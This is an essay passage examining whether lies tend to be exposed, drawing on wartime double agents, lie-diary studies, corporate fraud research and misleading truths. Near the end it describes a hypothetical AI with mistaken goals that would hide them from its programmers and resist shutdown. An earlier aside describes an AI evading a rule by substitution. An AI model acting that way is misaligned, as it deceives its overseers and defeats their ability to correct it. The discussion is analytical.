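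This protected MI5 from the usual overconfidence of liars, because it could change the story whenever the Germans reacted badly, which few other liars have been able to do.

On 9 June 1944, three days after the Allies landed in Normandy, Garbo reported that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Other double agents supported the story with reports of an army group of 11 invented divisions in south-east England. According to MI5, the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions near Calais throughout July and August in case the attack came. The attack never came, but on 29 July the Germans told Garbo that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

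Part of the reason is that Garbo had reported what the Allies intended to do, and plans can change. The same happened in 1943, when the British planted false papers on a corpse to suggest that the Allies would attack Greece. When the Allies landed in Sicily instead, the Germans concluded that the plan had changed, not that the papers were false. A lie about someone's intentions is hard to expose for much the same reason as a lie about why a woman resigned.

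The Germans also had reasons not to look closely. The Abwehr, their military intelligence service for most of the war, had no good system for comparing sources, and its officers in Madrid had staked their reputations on Garbo. One Abwehr officer told his interrogators that it was better to have an agent under enemy control than to have none. Garbo's network supplied so much information that German intelligence, at least in Spain, stopped trying to send other spies to Britain. This left it with no genuine agent who might have contradicted him.

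Pujol's case refutes the popular form of the exposure claim, that a large enough web of lies must collapse. One case can't refute the modest form, that liars tend to underestimate the danger, but this one doesn't support it either, because MI5 took the danger seriously. In September 1944, after a scare that the Germans were about to identify Pujol as a double agent, MI5 hid him and kept sending reports from his network.

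Garbo's success and Einfeld's failure made them famous, so neither case shows what usually happens. Garbo's success was not unique, though. German intelligence ran a similar deception in the occupied Netherlands, where the British were slow to accept that the Germans controlled their radio operators.

### What keeps a lie contained

These cases suggest several conditions that stop a lie from spreading or coming out:

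- few facts conflict with it;
- few people can check it, or they don't care to;
- others have to believe it only for a short time;
- the liar controls the channels through which contrary information would arrive;
- the liar has an acceptable way to refuse questions.

The table applies them, roughly, to lies discussed so far.

| Lie | Few traces | Few or uninterested checkers | Short need | Control of channels | Way to refuse |
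|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reason for resigning | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| False finishing time for a meeting | yes | partly | yes | no | partly |
| Claim to floss every day | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Nobody here" at the door | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Excuses to hide the refugee | no | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Garbo's network | no | partly | no | yes | yes |
| Einfeld's second Brennan | no | no | no | no | no |

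A lie can stay contained without meeting all of these conditions, because meeting one can make up for missing another. Garbo's network left many traces and had to last for years, so it depended heavily on MI5's control of what the Germans learned from Britain. Private individuals rarely have such control. Parents who tell a small child about Father Christmas have it for a few years, until classmates tell the child he isn't real.

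A liar who has an acceptable way to refuse questions needs fewer supporting lies. In the branching model's example, where R is 0.5, silence was too damaging in half of the cases where an honest answer would expose the lie. If silence is too damaging in only one in ten of those cases, R falls to 0.1, and the expected total of lies drops from 2 to about 1.1.

Garbo sometimes had to invent a reason not to answer the Germans' questions. In the summer of 1944 they wanted to know where their V-1 flying bombs were landing. Correct answers would have helped them aim, but false ones might have made them suspicious, so Harris arranged a fake arrest. Garbo returned to work a few days later with an apology from the Home Secretary for his unlawful detention and a good reason to keep away from London. This took more lies, but they were easier to defend than false reports of where the bombs had landed.

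### What can still go wrong

A defender of the entanglement argument can accept these examples and reply that liars don't know in advance which of their lies will stay contained. Suppose a man tells only lies that he thinks have a 1 percent chance of exposure. He is right about 19 out of every 20, but the other one has a 50 percent chance. His average risk is then about 3.5 percent per lie, and most of it comes from the one he misjudged. Einfeld would have been more likely to make such a mistake because his earlier false declarations had all worked.

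How much this matters depends on the stakes and the kind of lie. It is a serious problem for elegant lies told to protect a career, which are safe only if the liar knows which details are isolated. It hardly matters for the man at the dentist's, who would lose very little if he were wrong. The reply does not count against the grandmother, because she knew her lie was dangerous and told it anyway.

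Lies can also take work and hurt people even if nobody discovers them. MI5 found it enormously complex to keep Garbo's network consistent, and someone had to approve every report before it went out. The deception was harder on Pujol's family. According to the National Archives, which holds the files, his wife Araceli had helped set up the deception in Lisbon and make contact with the Allies. In London she was lonely and spoke no English, and MI5 discouraged her from befriending people in the Spanish community because it feared they had links to pro-German intelligence.

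In 1943 she threatened to go to the Spanish Embassy and reveal everything unless she could return to Spain. With MI5's help, Pujol told her that he was in prison because of what she had done. That evening one of his colleagues found her in the kitchen with the gas taps on. He thought there was a 90 percent chance that she was acting and a 10 percent chance of an accident. MI5 continued the pretence, and Pujol wrote a false statement to an imaginary tribunal. He was "released" only after she had accepted the blame and promised not to interfere again. The lie to the Germans had led Pujol and MI5 to lie to someone on their own side who had helped create it.

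After the war, Pujol feared revenge from surviving Nazis, so he faked his death from malaria in Angola in 1949 and moved to Venezuela. His wartime deception saved soldiers' lives in Normandy and may well have been worth these burdens, but few other lies do as much good. The reply that appeals to such burdens works against long deceptions of people one lives or works with, but it is weak against a single lie to a stranger or the few weeks of excuses that the refugee's hosts needed.

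New technology can expose a lie that was once contained, as genetic tests have shown. In 2008 a commenter described research on a device that used near-infrared light to measure activity at the front of the brain. It was meant to detect whether a suspect shown a photograph of a crime scene was remembering the place or seeing it for the first time. A reliable version would threaten lies about one's own mind, which are otherwise among the safest, though employers don't yet use such a device in job interviews.

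A new technology can expose an old lie only if some trace of it has survived, and exposure hurts the liar only if somebody still cares. A woman's true reason for resigning may survive in an email, but her own memory of it will blur. By the time Pujol published his autobiography in 1985, the Germans could no longer redeploy troops in response. When a lie is about who fathered a child, the evidence and people's interest in it both last as long as the people involved. The commenter who warned about digital trails suggested never doing anything that people would still be upset about twenty years later, which would rule out the lie about the child but not the one about flossing.

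## How often lies are found out

The exposure claim holds that lies come out more often, or with worse consequences, than liars expect. Testing it requires knowing what share of lies come out, and collecting scandals can't show that. Suppose people tell 10,000 serious lies in a year and 100 of them come out. Someone who searches the newspapers will find only those 100, and would have found the same 100 if people had told 200 lies or two million.

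Scandals are also a poor guide to how long lies last. The lies from 1990 that we know about today are the ones that were found out within 36 years, so lies look shorter-lived than they are. A few successful liars confess once it is safe, as Pujol did in his autobiography, but they are hardly typical either.

Researchers can get around this by recording lies when people tell them, before anyone knows whether they will be found out, or by looking for an event that suddenly made hidden lies easier to find.

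### A week of small lies

In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) asked 77 college students and 70 people from the wider community to write down every lie for a week, as they told it. Participants had to include even small lies, except for answering "fine" to a routine "How are you?" The students recorded 1,058 lies, about two a day each, and the community members recorded 477, about one a day each. At the end of the week, participants went through their records and said whether anyone had discovered each lie.

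On average, students said that people had discovered 23 percent of their lies, and community members said 15 percent. Students were unsure about another 16 percent, and community members about another 23 percent. If people had discovered all the lies they were unsure about, the total would be about 38 percent in both groups.

A student who tells 14 lies in a week can expect people to see through about three of them. But getting caught doesn't seem to have hurt the participants much. They rated the importance of not getting caught at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 9. Students said they would tell 73 percent of their lies again, and community members said the same of 82 percent.

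The liars' own reports probably miss some discoveries, since a friend who realises that the praise for her muffins was a lie may not say so. A one-week study also misses lies that are discovered years later. DePaulo and colleagues warn that their conclusions don't cover serious lies, which are much rarer and need a different kind of study.

The averages count each person equally, so someone who told two lies weighs as much as the student who told 46. This could matter, because a few people do much of the lying. Serota (2021) describes a survey of 1,000 American adults in which 60 percent reported no lies on the day in question and 5.3 percent told half of the lies. If such prolific liars are unusually good or bad at lying, the share of all lies that are discovered could be well above or below the diary figures.

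### How people catch a lie

Few of these discoveries can have come from watching the liar's face. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents, with 24,483 judges who had to tell lies from truths on the spot, without training or equipment. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They recognised 47 percent of the lies and 61 percent of the truths.

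Listeners judged 47 percent of lies and 39 percent of true statements to be lies, so the likelihood ratio of a bad impression is 0.47 / 0.39, or about 1.2. A listener who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a man is lying, and then dislikes something about his manner, should raise that estimate to about 6 percent.

Bond and DePaulo later looked for people who were unusually good at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best scores, around 75 percent, were no higher than lucky guessing would have produced. People with relevant experience had no advantage. According to the National Communication Association, police officers do no better than students, and training in nonverbal communication helps little.

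Liars seem to overestimate their chances of being caught. In an experiment that Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec published in 1998, people who lied to a small audience guessed that almost half of the listeners had spotted them. Only about a quarter had, which was little better than chance. For lies that listeners judge on the spot, this is the opposite of the exposure claim.

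Outside the laboratory, people can use evidence other than a liar's behaviour. In 2002 Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they had done it. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, report that most of the students had relied on something a third person told them, physical evidence, a confession, or a conflict with what they already knew. Most had discovered the lie hours, weeks or months after it was told. Across four studies of this kind, 82 percent of the clues people mentioned were unrelated to the liar's behaviour.

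*Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020) reports a different result from similar questions put to 70 students. Those who described a single lie mentioned an average of 3.1 behavioural clues and 1.8 non-behavioural ones. But 73 percent of them mentioned at least one non-behavioural clue. The counts also don't show which clue convinced them, since someone may notice three signs of nerves but be convinced only by a text message.

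Memory may also distort such accounts, so Sánchez and colleagues asked students to report lies as they discovered them. Over ten weeks, 25 students reported 67 lies. They discovered 61 percent of these without having suspected anything. In those cases, 83 percent of the clues were non-behavioural, most often physical evidence. They detected only 43 percent of the lies within ten minutes.

Most of the students weren't looking for a lie, but came across a fact that conflicted with one. These unexpected discoveries are good support for the causal version of the argument. The questioner in Yudkowsky's dialogue isn't suspicious either, and proposes a call to the boss out of kindness.

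People trying to spot lies also do better when they have outside facts. Sánchez and colleagues cite eight experiments in which observers who could only watch or listen were right 57 percent of the time, while those who also had other information were right 75 percent of the time. In another experiment, observers who knew only what the speakers stood to gain from lying or telling the truth were right 97 percent of the time, but those who also watched the speakers were right only 76 percent of the time.

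The ten-week study doesn't provide a rate of exposure, because nobody knows how many lies the students missed. A crude comparison suggests that they missed many. Each student found fewer than three lies, whereas the students in the 1996 diaries would have told about 137 each in ten weeks at their usual rate. If both groups lied equally often, and people hear roughly as many lies as they tell, the students caught about 2 percent. They surely didn't report every petty lie they noticed, and the two groups lived in different countries 25 years apart. Even so, 2 percent is far below 23 percent. Perhaps liars often wrongly think they have been caught, or people notice small lies and then forget them.

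The claim that lies get exposed looks weak for everyday lies. Between a few percent and about a third are discovered within days, and most of the liars would lie again. In experiments, liars overestimated their risk of being caught.

### What Andersen's collapse uncovered

Serious lies are too rare to study with diaries, but the collapse of the energy company Enron offers another way to count them. Enron failed in an accounting scandal in late 2001 and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. These companies all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to be careful, while journalists and investors searched Andersen's former clients for similar fraud.

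*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared the frauds uncovered at these companies with those uncovered at others. It counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the new scrutiny can't have deterred anyone from starting them.

Let F be the share of companies committing fraud, d the chance that a fraud comes out in normal times, and D the chance that it comes out under the extra scrutiny. The researchers could observe F × d at ordinary companies and F × D at Andersen's former clients. If F was the same in both groups, it cancels:

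(F × d) / (F × D) = d / D

In the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck explains that former Andersen companies had three times as much detected fraud as other companies. The detection rate at the former Andersen companies can't be higher than 100%, so at most about a third of frauds come out in normal times.

The exact figure depends on what counts as fraud.

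| Measure | Highest chance of detection in normal times |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 29% |
| Corrections to published accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 34% |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 47% |
| Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues think their method works best for fraud exposed by auditors and for corrected accounts. Based on those two measures, their best estimate is that 33 percent of fraud is detected, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. From this they estimate that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

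"Fraud" here means alleged fraud. Companies settle these cases before a verdict, so no court has found that anyone meant to deceive. The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no difference, but if fraud had been one and a half times as common among Andersen's clients, the upper limit on the detection rate would rise from a third to a half. Lawyers may also have been quicker to sue a company with Andersen's name on its accounts, which would make detection in normal times look rarer than it is. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put detection at only a quarter.

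Even if the true figure is a half, it is low for lies of this kind. A large public company publishes its accounts, pays an auditor to check them and has shareholders who lose money if the accounts are false. Such lies leave hundreds of traces for people whose job is to read them, yet many are never found out. As with Schön's duplicated graphs, the check rate can be low even where one would expect it to be high.

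The people whose job is to look for corporate fraud don't find most of it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all the reported cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004, which can show how fraud comes out but not how often. They found that exposure depended less on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission than on employees, journalists and the regulators of particular industries. People with access to information were significantly more likely to blow the whistle, and employees have that access without having to investigate.

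### How long many people can keep a secret

A large fraud usually has several participants, any of whom may talk. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long such a secret can last, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to show how implausible it is that, for example, NASA faked the Moon landings. For a fixed number of conspirators N, his formula is

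L(t) = 1 − exp( −t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] )

Here L(t) is the chance that the secret has come out after t years, and p is the chance that a particular conspirator reveals it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one conspirator does so that year. It has the same form as the chance that at least one of a lie's traces exposes it, with people in place of traces.

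Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one conspirator exposes the secret in a given year, from three secrets that had come out: the American surveillance programme PRISM; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated; and a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI. For PRISM, he assumed that 30,000 people had kept the secret for about six years. If they had an even chance of keeping it that long, p is about four in a million. He used this estimate, the lowest of the three, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, a faked Moon landing involving 411,000 people, roughly NASA's peak workforce, would have had a 95 percent chance of being exposed within 3.7 years. To have a 95 percent chance of keeping a secret for five years, a conspiracy could include at most about 2,500 people.

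Grimes also considered secrets whose keepers gradually die. He put the number still alive at time t into the same formula, and this was a mistake. As N shrinks, the formula can make the chance that the secret has ever come out go down, although a secret that came out in its tenth year is still out in its fiftieth. The calculation should add up each year's risk instead:

L(t) = 1 − exp( −∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁽ˢ⁾] ds )

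Grimes published a correction later that year. The estimate of 3.7 years assumes a constant number of conspirators, so the mistake doesn't affect it. But the formula also gives odd results for very large groups. The bracket can never exceed 1, so the formula gives even a plot involving everyone on Earth a 37 percent chance of lasting a year.

Critics' more basic objection was that Grimes estimated p only from secrets that had been exposed. If only one programme like PRISM in ten came out within six years, instead of one in two, p would be about seven times smaller, and a faked Moon landing would take about 14 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. People who believe in the hoax think NASA has kept the secret since 1969, which is still far longer. For a conspiracy of 50 people, though, the model predicts centuries of secrecy with either value of p, so it gives no reason to expect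 exposure.

An opposite error may partly offset this one. The figure of 30,000 was the whole staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only a few hundred people knew, each of them was much more likely to reveal it than Grimes's estimate implies.

The codebreakers who helped MI5 check on Garbo provide a rough test of Grimes's model. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park by the end of the war, and the public didn't learn what they had done until the 1970s. With Grimes's value of p, a secret shared by that many people has about a one in three chance of lasting 29 years, so this case doesn't refute the model. It does show that a secret can outlast its usefulness when the people who know it believe in keeping it and fear prosecution.

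The formula covers only leaks by people who are in on the lie. It leaves out discovery by outsiders, who might notice that two graphs match or that a witness was already dead. It is therefore little help in estimating how often a lone liar is caught, which is the case the entanglement argument began with.

### What Yudkowsky expected in 2008

In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, Yudkowsky guessed that technology would expose more lies, including many about parentage, which he expected to "blow up when genetic testing becomes more common". He was right. In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, 15 percent of American adults said they had taken a mail-in DNA test, and 27 percent of those had learned of close relatives they hadn't known about. In 2022, Christi Guerrini and colleagues published a survey of more than 23,000 users of a service that matches people with their genetic relatives.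 It found that 61 percent had learned something new about themselves or their relatives, and some had learned that a parent who raised them was not their biological parent.

These surveys don't measure how often lies are exposed. People who buy such tests may already have suspicions, and many of the secrets the tests uncover involved silence or a parent's honest mistake rather than a lie. But the tests do expose some lies in ways the liars could hardly have foreseen. Even if a mother who has kept a secret for 40 years refuses to take a test, one taken by a cousin she has never met can reveal it.

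The same thing happened to Joseph DeAngelo, who committed murders and rapes in California in the 1970s and 1980s. For much of that time, no laboratory could identify a person from DNA left at a crime scene, as his was. In 2018, investigators compared DNA from one of his crimes with profiles on a genealogy website, found distant relatives and traced the family tree to him.

Yudkowsky also thought some lies might come out sooner "if the neuroscientists ever succeed in building a really good lie detector". They don't seem to have succeeded. In some experiments, brain scans have detected cooperative volunteers' lies very accurately. But in 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues taught volunteers to make tiny, hidden finger and toe movements during the scan, and accuracy fell from 100 percent to 33 percent. In 2012 an American federal appeals court upheld a decision to keep such a scan out of a fraud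 trial, partly because nobody knew how often the method went wrong outside the laboratory.

His guess about faces was the least successful. He wrote that the psychologist Paul Ekman, who studied tiny movements of the facial muscles, could probably read off a "sizeable fraction of the world's lies right now". In the same year Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke examined 697 genuine and faked facial expressions and found such movements in only 2 percent of them, including some of the genuine ones. American airports employed officers to look for behavioural signs of deception, a method based partly on Ekman's work. In 2013 government auditors reported that the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007 and that there was no good evidence it worked.

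The guess that came true depends the most on entanglement. A child's DNA is a permanent physical effect of who the parents were, and a match can have a likelihood ratio in the millions. A twitch of the mouth has many possible causes besides lying, so its likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

### Lies that leave records

The exposure claim has better support for high-stakes lies that leave records, mainly because the consequences of exposure are severe. In 2008 Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin traced more than 2,000 people whom American authorities had held responsible for false financial reports. About 93 percent of them lost their jobs, and 28 percent faced criminal charges. These cases were serious enough for the authorities to act, so the average exposed fraud is probably less ruinous.

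A manager with a one in three chance of exposure for each fraud will probably get away with any one of them. If he commits three, and their chances of exposure are independent, the risk that at least one comes out is about 70 percent. Dyck and colleagues estimate that even a fraud that never comes out reduces a company's equity value by 11 percent, because of the cost of covering it up, compared with 25 percent for one that does. But shareholders bear most of that loss, so it may not deter the manager.

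It is harder to say whether such liars underestimate the risk, because nobody has asked a representative group of them before they lied. Eugene Soltes interviewed nearly 50 executives convicted of white-collar crimes for *Why They Do It* (2016) and found that many had hardly weighed the consequences. That fits the exposure claim, but all of them had been caught, and executives who were never caught may have thought about the risk more carefully.

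## Silence and misleading truths

A company that has published false accounts has to keep them looking true year after year, while one that refuses to discuss its plans has no false story to maintain. *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* ends with a similar comparison, ranking honesty and silence as safer than outright lies because they carry less of the risk that multiplies. Yudkowsky doesn't mention true statements chosen to mislead, which are neither honesty nor silence nor, strictly speaking, lies.

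Suppose the man in his dialogue had said "I'd rather not tell you" instead of claiming to have been on a business trip. The missing hotel bill wouldn't contradict anything he had said. A receipt from somewhere else could still reveal where he had been, but the questioner would learn only what he had kept from her. If he had lied, she would also learn that she couldn't rely on his word. He could later tell her everything without contradicting himself, whereas after a lie, telling the truth would mean admitting he had deceived her.

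In *Secrets vs. Lies*, the philosopher Mahon defines keeping a secret as withholding information without deception. His scale runs from candour (volunteering more than the conversation requires) through reticence and secrecy to deception and lying. Bok held that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. Mahon argues that secrets may need one too, though a weaker one. Even when a secret is easier to justify than a lie, it can be harder to maintain.

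### Refusals that give the answer away

Silence protects a secret only if the listener can't work out why the speaker is silent. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Yudkowsky imagines that he spent last night hiding a fugitive marijuana seller. When someone casually asks what he was doing, he replies that he can't confirm or deny anything. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that he hides a fugitive one night in 1,000 and always refuses to answer afterwards, but refuses after only one ordinary night in 100. A refusal is 100 times as likely if he hid someone, so it should raise the listener's estimate of the chance that he did from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent.

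If he gave the same reply after every night, its likelihood ratio would be 1, so the listener would learn nothing. Yudkowsky calls this policy Glomarization, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a salvage ship whose work the CIA would neither confirm nor deny. He thinks it suits someone who never says which submarines carry nuclear weapons, or an author who never says which anonymous works are his. It doesn't suit questions about an ordinary evening, because the speaker might want to hide so many things that he would have to stop answering questions. Federal agents also wouldn't know about the speaker's policy, and it probably wouldn't impress them.

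Economists have a more general argument, known as unraveling, that silence reveals what people are hiding. Suppose restaurants have hygiene grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each can either display its true grade in its window or leave the window blank. If diners assume that a blank window means an average grade of 3, restaurants with a 4 or a 5 will display theirs. The blank windows then belong to the 1s, 2s and 3s, whose average is 2, so the 3s display theirs as well. The 2s follow, leaving only the 1s with blank windows.

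Real listeners often don't reason this far. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had some participants decide whether to disclose private information to others. The senders disclosed what was favourable and withheld what wasn't, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Refusing to answer can still make people think less of the speaker. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments in which declining to answer often made a worse impression than admitting something unsavoury. PBS describes one in which participants chose between a job candidate who admitted getting an F and one who wouldn't say. They chose the one who admitted it 89 percent of the time. They thought both had probably failed, but trusted the silent one less.

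People who withheld information didn't foresee this reaction, so people underestimate the risk of silence too. But silence doesn't create a need for more deception in the way Yudkowsky has in mind, since the silent candidate may lose the job but never has to forge a transcript.

Silence may also seem more honest to the speaker than to the listener. Yudkowsky quotes the abstract of *The surprising costs of silence*, which reports seven experiments with 3,883 people on deception meant to help the person deceived. Speakers often thought leaving something out was more ethical than telling a kind lie, while the people they deceived often thought the opposite.

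### A trip to Manchester

Suppose a man's firm sends him to Manchester for a one-hour client meeting on Thursday morning, and he stays until Saturday to gamble. When his wife asks where he has been, he says, "The firm sent me to Manchester to see a client." His answer is true, but she concludes that he worked for three days. The table compares him with a man who went to Manchester only to gamble and invented the business trip.

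| What happens next | He invented the trip | He had the one-hour meeting |
|---|---|---|
| She asks about the client | He makes one up | He describes the real one |
| She wants to thank his boss | He says the boss is away | He still has to put her off, because the boss knows how short the meeting was |
| She finds a casino receipt | He makes up an excuse | He says, truthfully, that the client's office was nearby, and hopes she stops there |
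| She asks if he worked all three days | He says yes | He has to lie, refuse or confess |
| She learns everything | She has caught him in several lies | She may not be able to point to a single false sentence |

In both cases, the wife's false belief conflicts with the casino receipt and the boss's diary. The trace claim therefore also applies to misleading truths, if we count the facts that conflict with what the listener believes. The man who had a meeting is better off because he has true things to say when she asks questions.

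Misleading with the truth reduces the number of lies much more than the amount of deception. In the branching model's example, each lie forces another 0.5 on average, for a total of two including the first. Suppose the man who had the meeting faces just as many awkward questions but can answer four out of five with another misleading truth. He answers the fifth with a lie, and from then on he keeps lying. He still deceives his wife twice per trip on average, but he tells only about one lie every three trips, compared with six for the man who invents his trips.

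Having said something true may not help a person much once the deception is discovered. In his memoirs, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls stealing a door in his fraternity house as a student. The president asked each member in turn whether he had taken it, and Feynman said yes in a tone that everyone took for a joke. When he later admitted the theft, the others accused him of lying, because they remembered only that nobody had confessed. In 2017 Todd Rogers and colleagues studied negotiators who misled people with true statements. The negotiators tended to stress that they had told the truth, while the people they had misled stressed the false impression. The tactic put the negotiators' reputations at risk.

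### Davis's objection

Zack M. Davis, a writer on LessWrong, argues that a rule against literal falsehood does little to prevent deception. His *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019) replies to *Meta-Honesty*, where Yudkowsky discusses what he calls the wizard's code. The wizards in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea* may withhold the truth but never say anything false. Yudkowsky had suggested that people could train themselves by checking whether every sentence they say is literally true.

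Davis points out that this question can be about whether the sentence is true as the audience will understand it or whether it is true on some possible interpretation. The first is hard to establish because ordinary speech is full of metaphor. Someone who tells a study group "Look how far we've come today!" isn't lying, even though nobody has left the room. The second rules out very little. Davis could hardly remember telling an unambiguous lie, but he thinks that whenever people speak, they choose their words for some purpose besides informing the listener.

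He expects a ban on lying to push people towards other kinds of deception, and compares this to a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. If the designers of a happiness-maximising AI forbid it from giving people heroin, it will give them cocaine instead. Likewise, someone who has a strong incentive to deceive but follows a rule against false sentences may become very good at misleading people while feeling honest.

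Davis's main example comes from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government institute issues a report to discredit a new alloy called Rearden Metal. Davis imagines the report's author as a scientist who checks that each sentence is literally true. In the report, the institute warns that a fissure may appear after heavy use and that nobody can entirely rule out an unknown molecular reaction. Such sentences would be true of almost any metal, so no test result can conflict with them. The institute never needs a supporting lie, and the railway that wants to use the alloy can't demand a retraction. The report misleads readers because they assume a scientific institute wouldn't issue a warning without a good reason.

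Davis had worked out the mathematics of selection in an earlier post, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Each head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads. If the reporter would have described those three flips whatever they showed, the odds that the coin favours heads are

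2³ = 8 to 1, or about 89 percent.

If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are

2³ / 2⁷ = 1 to 16, or about 6 percent.

A listener who knows how the reporter chooses which flips to mention will get the right answer, but one who guesses wrong may be badly misled. With enough flips, a reporter whom people wrongly trust can make them believe almost anything. For example, a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time will produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, and a dishonest reporter could mention only those.

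Checking each reported flip wouldn't expose her, because each report is true. She has to protect a false belief about how she chose which flips to report. If someone asks whether there were any other flips, she is in the same position as the man whose wife asks if he worked all three days. Davis recommends being open about the selection, since "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind".

He concedes that a ban on false statements still has some use. An enemy who can report only real facts can do less damage than one who can also make things up. For example, if ten coin flips all land heads, a reporter who can't lie can't claim that any landed tails.

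### Alexander on the news media

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks misleading news stories usually work by leaving out facts that would put them in context. In *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media* (2022), he goes through supposed counterexamples sent by readers and argues that outlets from The New York Times to the conspiracy site Infowars very rarely make up facts.

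One was an Infowars article suggesting that the 2012 school shooting at Sandy Hook in Connecticut never happened, because an FBI table listed no murders there that year. The table is real, but it used reports from local police, and the state police had investigated the shooting. Another article cited a poll in which 3.5 percent of people said someone in their household had died of Covid, and 7.9 percent said someone had died of the vaccine. The poll was real too, but Alexander suspects people misunderstood the question. If their answers were right, the vaccine would have killed several million people, and doctors and morgues would have noticed.

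The idea that vaccines killed millions conflicts with an enormous number of facts. But the article only reported what a poll had found, and reported it accurately, so a fact-checker would not find a false sentence in it. If Alexander is right, misleading stories like this are easier to sustain than lies because their writers rarely have to defend an invented fact.

His evidence can't show how often this happens, since he looked at articles that readers suggested or that he found through quick searches. Some of his examples also originated in a lie. The New York Times accurately reported an Iraqi defector's claim to have worked on secret weapons sites, but a later article suggested that the defector had been lying.

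One reader objected that a court had ordered $965 million in damages over Infowars' claims that the shooting was a hoax and the bereaved parents were actors. Alexander replied that the article readers had sent him relied on real facts. This doesn't answer the whole objection, because the claim about the parents was false whatever the FBI's table showed. It was a lie only if the people making it didn't believe it, and Alexander thinks most conspiracy theorists do believe what they write. The verdict suggests that plain falsehoods are riskier than selected facts, since the parents probably couldn't have won such a sum over the FBI table alone.

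A reader who knows how a source selects its facts can partly correct for the selection, as with the coin. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Bounded Distrust* that people can learn a lot from an untrustworthy source if they understand its incentives and unwritten rules, but he calls this a difficult skill.

### Lies or all deception?

If the entanglement argument applies only to false statements, a deceiver who accepts it should mislead people with true statements instead. He would need fewer supporting lies, and fact-checkers would have less to correct.

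The argument could instead apply to every attempt to give someone a false belief. This fits its causal reasoning better, because the same facts conflict with the wife's idea of the trip whether her husband lied to her or misled her. LessWrong's wiki entry *Not Technically A Lie* says there is "little practical distinction" between lying and misleading, and lists *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* as a related post. Mahon notes that the philosopher Jennifer Saul considers them morally on a par.

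But if the argument covers all deception, its claim that one deception leads to more becomes weaker, since a skilled deceiver can often answer the next question truthfully too. An AI safety advocate who tells officials only about his milder worries has no false statement to defend, though he may be in trouble if someone asks what else he believes. This danger is serious only when such direct questions are likely, so anyone who thinks it wrong to mislead listeners who never ask needs a reason other than the risk of getting caught.

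## From the risk of lying to a near-absolute rule against it

Someone who learns that lies are riskier than he thought could tell fewer of them and choose them more carefully. The rule claim is that he should instead follow a near-absolute rule against lying, even when he has weighed a particular lie and concluded that it is worth telling.

Yudkowsky defends rules of this kind in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), which he published five days after *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*.

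### Rules that override a conclusion

Yudkowsky starts with an AI whose programmers are still working on its goals. Suppose they make a mistake, and it ends up wanting to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. It then has a reason to hide this from them. If the programmers learned that the AI had decided to deceive them, they should suspect a mistake in its goals before believing that the deception was a good idea. So he would like such an AI to shut itself down whenever it decides to fool its programmers, without first considering whether shutting down is wise, because its faulty goals would lead it to decide against it. He admits that he doesn't yet know how to build this.

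Yudkowsky applies the same idea to people. You should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, he writes, "even if it's the right thing to do", because you are far more likely to have made a mistake. He calls this kind of rule an ethical injunction. The philosopher Toby Ord complained in the comments that the wording was confused, and suggested "even if you are exceedingly confident that it is the right thing to do". Yudkowsky thought this made it sound too easy to tell what seems right from what is right. But Ord's version is clearer, and it is strong enough for the argument.

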